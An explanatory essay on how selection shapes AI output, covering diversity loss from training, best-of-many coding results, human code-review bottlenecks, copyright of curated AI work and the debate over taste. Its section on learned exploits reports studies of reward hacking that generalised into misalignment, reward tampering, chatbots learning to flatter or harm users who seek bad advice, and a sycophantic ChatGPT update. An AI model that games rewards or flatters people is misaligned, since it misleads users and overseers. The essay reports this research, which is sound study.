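Training seems to suppress variety more than destroy it. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of it by asking a model for five responses with the probability of each, instead of one response at a time. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the diversity the model had before this training. When asked to name a US state, models kept giving a few answers, such as California and Texas. When asked for a list with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures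 close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. More capable models benefited more. A magazine stuck with a thousand similar poems may therefore gain more from changing its request than its judge.

### Better single answers, fewer different ones

A similar loss occurs in programming and mathematics, where raters' tastes can't explain it because a test decides which answers earn a reward. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. They measured how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of 128 attempts was correct. If the tests are reliable, the second figure is the accuracy of best-of-128.

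| Problems | Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| CodeContests | 128 | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 21.1% | 26.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 128 | 51.0% | 49.3% |

The trained model is better for someone who wants one program, but the untrained model is slightly better for someone who can test 128.

This can happen because training mostly reinforces solutions that the model already finds fairly often. A model that solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance drops to 12%, while accuracy on a single attempt falls by only 0.9 percentage points.

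The losses in the table are small, but Bagirov and colleagues cite work that found the same pattern in mathematics and visual reasoning. Newer results on database queries show a larger loss. Moussa and colleagues report that training raised accuracy on single attempts from 25.3% to between 52% and 56%. With 128 attempts, however, three of the five training methods scored 68–69%, below the untrained model's 73.6%. The approach that became dominant after training was not necessarily the one the original model had used most, and was sometimes one it had rarely used.

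In these cases, training with one selector left less for the next selector to choose from. Developers who know that users will pick the best of several attempts can train the model for that use instead. Bagirov and colleagues reward each attempt according to the best result in the groups it belongs to, so training pushes less toward making every attempt alike. This raised the best-of-several score by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods.

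### When a learned exploit spreads

Training can also make a selector's mistakes permanent, with effects that may reach well beyond the original task. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid published a study of models that had learned to exploit flaws in the company's production training tasks. According to Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the models became generally misaligned, both on safety evaluations and on realistic tasks for agents. Measures that reduced the misalignment included more varied safety training and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions openly ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a general habit.

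Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the study is hard to reproduce because it used closed models and gave few details of the training. But its findings fit an earlier experiment by Denison and others, in which models that had learned easy exploits later tampered with their own reward in a situation they hadn't trained on. If these results hold more widely, a flaw in one evaluator can affect how a model behaves in situations where that evaluator is never used.

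Eshuijs and colleagues studied when models learn harmful exploits by training 11 open models of up to 14 billion parameters in three settings: a life-coaching chatbot, a general advice chatbot and political discussion. Another model simulated the users' satisfaction, which served as the reward. Half of the users wanted bad advice, such as encouragement to take up smoking, or wanted the chatbot to echo their politics. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the other users.

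Larger models learned harmful behaviour less than smaller ones in life coaching, but more in the other two settings. Presenting the general advice chatbot as a therapist removed the disadvantage of size in that setting. The larger models seemed to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but also to be better at noticing from someone's tone when they wanted approval.

In life coaching, safety training rather than size protected the larger models from learning to exploit users. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to do so about as much as the smallest chatbots did. The researchers explain that, in their method, a model learns only from responses it has just written, so if earlier training has made a harmful response very unlikely, there is usually none to reward.

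Selecting from more candidates weakens this protection. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five responses to each prompt, while an earlier study trained on the ten best and ten worst of 160. A harmful response that occurs once in a thousand attempts has a 0.5% chance of appearing among five responses and a 15% chance among 160. The protection is also hard to assess from a model's initial behavior. One 4-billion-parameter model did not treat some users more harmfully than others at the start of training, but by the end it exploited users more than the smaller models did. The users in these experiments were simulated, and much larger models may behave differently.

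### Yesterday's selector

The same set of preferences can therefore shape selection at one time and generation at another. Once developers have trained a generator on a reward model's scores, the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes, help determine which poems the generator produces for ranking. The generator also inherited leanings from text that people wrote and, in many cases, that editors chose to publish.

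If all those earlier choices count as selection, almost every value does enter through some selector, but the magazine can no longer use the strong claim to decide what to change. Correcting today's scorer doesn't undo the effects of earlier scorers on the generator. When OpenAI found that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, removing the thumbs-up signal from future training would not have fixed the model people were already using, so the company had to withdraw it.

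The proposed test of the weak claim, which swaps the selector and then the generator to see which matters more, has a similar complication. If the old selector helped train the generator, the test will underestimate the selector's influence, because part of it remains in the generator when only the selector is replaced. A magazine that has spent years retraining its generator on its readers' favourite poems could install a new scorer that rates funny poems highly in an afternoon. But to have many funny poems to choose from, it might need to go back to a generator saved before the retraining, or to the poems its readers turned down.

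## What is left for people to choose?

Suppose the magazine's generator now writes 100,000 winter poems. An editor who spent a minute on each would need about 42 working weeks to read them, so a model picks out 100 and the editor chooses one of those. We can estimate how much of the choosing each did by counting in bits, where one bit is a choice that halves the number of candidates. Getting from 100,000 poems to one takes

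$$\log_2 100{,}000 = \log_2 1{,}000 + \log_2 100 \approx 10.0 + 6.6 = 16.6 \text{ bits}.$$

The model supplies about 10 bits of selection by discarding 999 of every 1,000 poems, and the editor supplies the other 6.6, so by this count the model does 60% of the selecting. A curation coefficient of one in 1,000 is also about 10 bits.

### What the count leaves out

Bits measure how far a choice narrows the pool, not how much it improves the result. An editor who picked from the shortlist at random would also supply 6.6 bits. To see how much the choices improve the result, we can return to the bell-curve model and assume that the scorer's scores correlate at 0.6 with true value and that the editor judges true value perfectly.

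| How the magazine chooses | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| Model shortlists 100, editor picks at random | 2.0 |
| Model prints its own top scorer | 2.6 |
| Model shortlists 100, editor picks the best | 4.1 |
| Editor reads all 100,000 | 4.4 |

The editor's 6.6 bits of selection add as much value as the model's 10, because the editor applies the right standard and the model applies a rough copy of it. Reading 100 poems gives the magazine most of the benefit of reading them all. But the editor can't bring back anything the model rejected. If the model gives funny poems low scores, the shortlist may contain none, and the editor can't tell from those 100 poems that the model rejected the funny ones.

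The count also omits earlier choices. Choosing winter from a list of 16 subjects takes only 4 bits but rules out every poem about anything else. Telling the model to prefer funny poems to melancholy ones takes one bit and could replace the whole shortlist. An editor who wrote the model's rubric therefore deserves some credit for the model's 10 bits of selection. There is no obvious way to determine how much, because the model's training also affected how it applied the rubric.

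People can have a large influence even when they do very little selecting. *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes a seven-month poetry workshop for GPT-4, held in Hebrew. In each session the researchers introduced a principle, had the model draft poems, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the lesson for use in later sessions. The researchers did not retrain the model. For a test with readers, they had it write 30 poems and kept 20 to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics, which amounts to about 0.6 bits of selection per poem.

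The model also sorted 50 of its poems into sections and put them in order for a book. An editor at the publisher removed a few and moved others. By a count of bits, people would get very little credit for this book, but Tohar and colleagues acknowledge that they may have passed on their preferences to the model through the workshop.

### How much can people review?

Researchers worried about tiring out human selectors long before language models. In interactive evolution, the method behind Picbreeder, a person picks the parents of each new set of pictures or sounds. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and reported that fatigue usually limits a search to 10 or 20 generations. Each set also has to be small enough for its pictures to fit on a screen or for a person to remember its sounds.

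Still, a person can do a lot of selecting within those limits. Someone who picks one of 20 pictures in each of 20 generations sees only 400 pictures but supplies up to 86 bits of information, far more than it takes to pick one poem from 100,000. So few pictures are enough because the program builds each new set from the last choice, and the person never has to look at descendants of pictures they have already rejected. The true figure is probably much lower than 86, since pictures with the same parents often look alike and some choices will be nearly arbitrary.

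Fatigue makes a person's choice less valuable, even though the choice still contains the same number of bits. If the magazine's editor is so tired that their ranking of the shortlist correlates at 0.5 with the ranking they would give after a night's sleep, their choice adds 1.0 to the poem's expected value instead of 2.0.

Software companies now have this problem on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. Developers reached the target after ten months. Compared with early 2025, the company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as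 many to handle. The typical pull request had also become longer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. About 85% of pull requests were merged, so everyone who could reject one together supplied an average of 0.23 bits per pull request. That figure doesn't include improvements reviewers make by commenting, but a smaller share of changes received comments than before.

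This doesn't seem to have made the software suddenly worse. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI. The study shows that people examined less of the code, but it does not yet show how this affected the software.

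Developers in another study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), reported that the extra reviewing can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review did not find it easier to keep up. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

### More code, few more releases

If people are the bottleneck, extra output should pile up before the stages that need them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this in data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended:

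| Output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at every step towards something a user can install. To explain this, the researchers model each stage as combining what arrives from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally (a simplification), the output of a stage is

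$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $A$ is the amount of code arriving and $H$ is human effort. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output by 24%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, and after that the only way to get more is to add human effort.

Users are at the end of the process. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Perhaps many of these apps aren't worth using, which would mean developers are choosing badly what to build. Or perhaps users have too many apps to choose from and need more time to find the good ones. The data don't show which explanation is right.

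### Poems with and without a human selector

An early experiment tested what a human selector adds. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the opening lines of human poems and had it continue them. In one condition the researchers picked the best result, and in the other they took one at random. Readers saw a machine's poem beside a human's and earned money for identifying which was which. They could do so reliably only when the machine's poem had been chosen at random.

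So a person's choice helped GPT-2's poems pass as human, just as a strict anthologist makes a poetry program look better than it is. But *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a later study of Czech poetry, describes the differences between the two conditions as small. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), readers in the first of the two experiments still preferred the human poems, choosing them 57% of the time, even though amateurs had written them and the researchers had picked the machine's poems.

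AI-written poems can now pass as human without a selector. *GPT Poetry* discusses a later experiment that used the first five poems ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in the style of each of ten poets, regardless of quality. Readers still struggled to tell them from the poets' own work. In Tohar and colleagues' test, 50 humanities students and graduates labelled 54% of the poems by established poets as human, and 52% of the model's.

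A selector may still help when the goal is a good poem. In a haiku experiment mentioned in the Czech study, readers couldn't tell human poems from AI ones, but they rated AI haiku that a person had intervened in as the most beautiful. A magazine's readers want a poem they will enjoy, and that is a much higher standard than passing as human.

### Can choosing make someone an author?

US copyright law protects only what a human author contributes, so officials have had to decide whether choosing an output is such a contribution. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over current AI systems to count as authors of the output. It compared revising a prompt and trying again to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more results to pick from but no more control over any of them. On this reasoning, picking one poem from 100,000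 doesn't make the editor its author.

A person can own the copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of AI-made material. In 2023, the US Copyright Office applied this rule to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from Midjourney. It protected the text and the author's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

In January 2025 the Office also registered a single image on this basis, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, started with a generated picture and made about 35 edits, each time marking part of the picture, generating replacements and keeping the ones he wanted. The Office refused the application at first, but accepted it after Keirsey documented the process with a time-lapse video. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the parts, so it doesn't stop anyone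 from reusing a part on its own.

Counting bits gives some support to the distinction between picking one output and arranging several. Ten poems can go in about 3.6 million different orders, so choosing an order takes up to 21.8 bits, more than picking one poem from 100,000. An arrangement therefore leaves more room for a person's decisions. But the legal test is whether the choice was creative, and the number of bits can't show that, because someone who shuffles the pages uses just as many.

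Later rulings have not moved this line. In March 2025 a federal appeals court decided *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the only author of a picture, and the court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had claimed no human contribution in his application, the appeals court didn't have to decide how much choosing by a person would have been enough.

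### The 2026 argument about taste

In 2026 many people in the technology industry decided that taste was the skill AI would leave to humans. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it "a new core skill". Celine Nguyen complains in *Why We Like Things*, an essay published in *Asterisk* in August, that the people who say this rarely explain what taste is. It also seems odd to expect AI to write novels and prove theorems but never to acquire taste. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already contain people's judgments of taste, from literary criticism to ratings of the models' answers. He also said that industry leaders talk about taste because they are anxious about losing their own skills.

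On one view, people can express themselves through curation. A friend can learn a good deal about someone from a playlist of songs other people wrote, and the same may be true of a set of AI-generated pictures they chose. We could test part of this by having ten people each choose 20 pictures from the same thousand, then asking their friends to match the sets to the people. If the friends are right much more than 10% of the time, the choices carry information about who made them. The test could also show whether a model's shortlist makes people's selections more alike, but not whether expressing oneself this way is as valuable as drawing a picture.

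*But where does taste come from?* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) argues that taste comes from practising a craft, failing at it and finding out what you like. Famous exceptions such as Steve Jobs and the music producer Rick Rubin chose among the work of people who had exceptional taste themselves. Someone who chooses among a language model's outputs is choosing among averages, and so needs better taste than Jobs did.

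Takagi's survey gives some evidence against the strongest version of this claim. It reports that most people can tell good lighting from bad in computer graphics, even if they lack the skill to produce it. In one comparison, choosing among lighting designs that a program had evolved helped beginners but made no significant difference to experienced designers. So some taste comes before practice, but telling good lighting from bad is easier than choosing among several excellent designs, and practice may matter more for that harder choice.

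Lemmer-Webber also thinks that using generative AI dulls people's taste, as living with a smell stops them from noticing it. The evidence is one blogger who, after a year of reading AI text every day, published a post that readers thought a model had written. The blogger came to suspect that they had picked up the rhythms of AI text. One case proves little, but this may be the easiest claim in the dispute to test. Researchers could randomly assign writers to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how well the two groups pick out good unpublished writing.

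Su (2026), in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, expects talk of taste to fade as talk of "prompt engineering" did. People expected writing good prompts to be a lasting profession, but models stopped needing such careful instructions. Su points out that some people use "taste" to mean whatever AI can't do yet, and others use it to mean a quality that only humans could ever have. No experiment could refute either group's claim that AI lacks taste, because the first group will change its examples and the second has made the claim true by definition.

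A third meaning of taste is the ability to tell what the public will love. Su accepts that a few people have this ability but says most don't, or at least not more than AI does. This claim can be tested. The apps that nobody used are consistent with it, though users may not have found them yet. Comparisons of models with experts have had mixed results so far. A trained model predicts citations well, but the best models still judge safety proposals less well than experienced researchers. Su doesn't quite say that models will acquire taste, although others in the industry do.

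The comparison with prompt engineering fits only some choices of taste. A prompt is only a means to a result, so nobody misses writing prompts once a model can follow a plain request. Some choices of taste are also means to a result, such as guessing which cover will sell more copies. But when an editor decides what kind of magazine to publish, there is no further result that a model could predict better than the editor. A model can predict the decision, and the editor may welcome the suggestion, but the prediction is right only if the editor agrees.

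Celine Nguyen describes learning design in a way that could also describe training a model: years of looking at images online, followed by feedback from teachers and colleagues. But Nguyen thinks people learn from fewer and stranger things. For example, Nguyen always orders cardamom pastries because of a former girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish at home. The essay follows Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant in treating a judgment of taste as an attempt to win other people's agreement when no proof could compel it. A model that matched all of an editor's choices would still leave out the discussion in which the editor defends a poem to a colleague who hates it, and perhaps changes their own mind.

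The essay also notes that good taste keeps shifting, because a style everyone admires soon becomes dull. If so, a model trained on past verdicts should get worse at predicting new ones as fashions change. The model that learned to predict citations did as well on papers from 2025 as on earlier ones, but a year may be too short for a fashion to pass. A better test would be to train a model on the poems magazines chose in one decade and count how many of their choices from the next decade it would reject.
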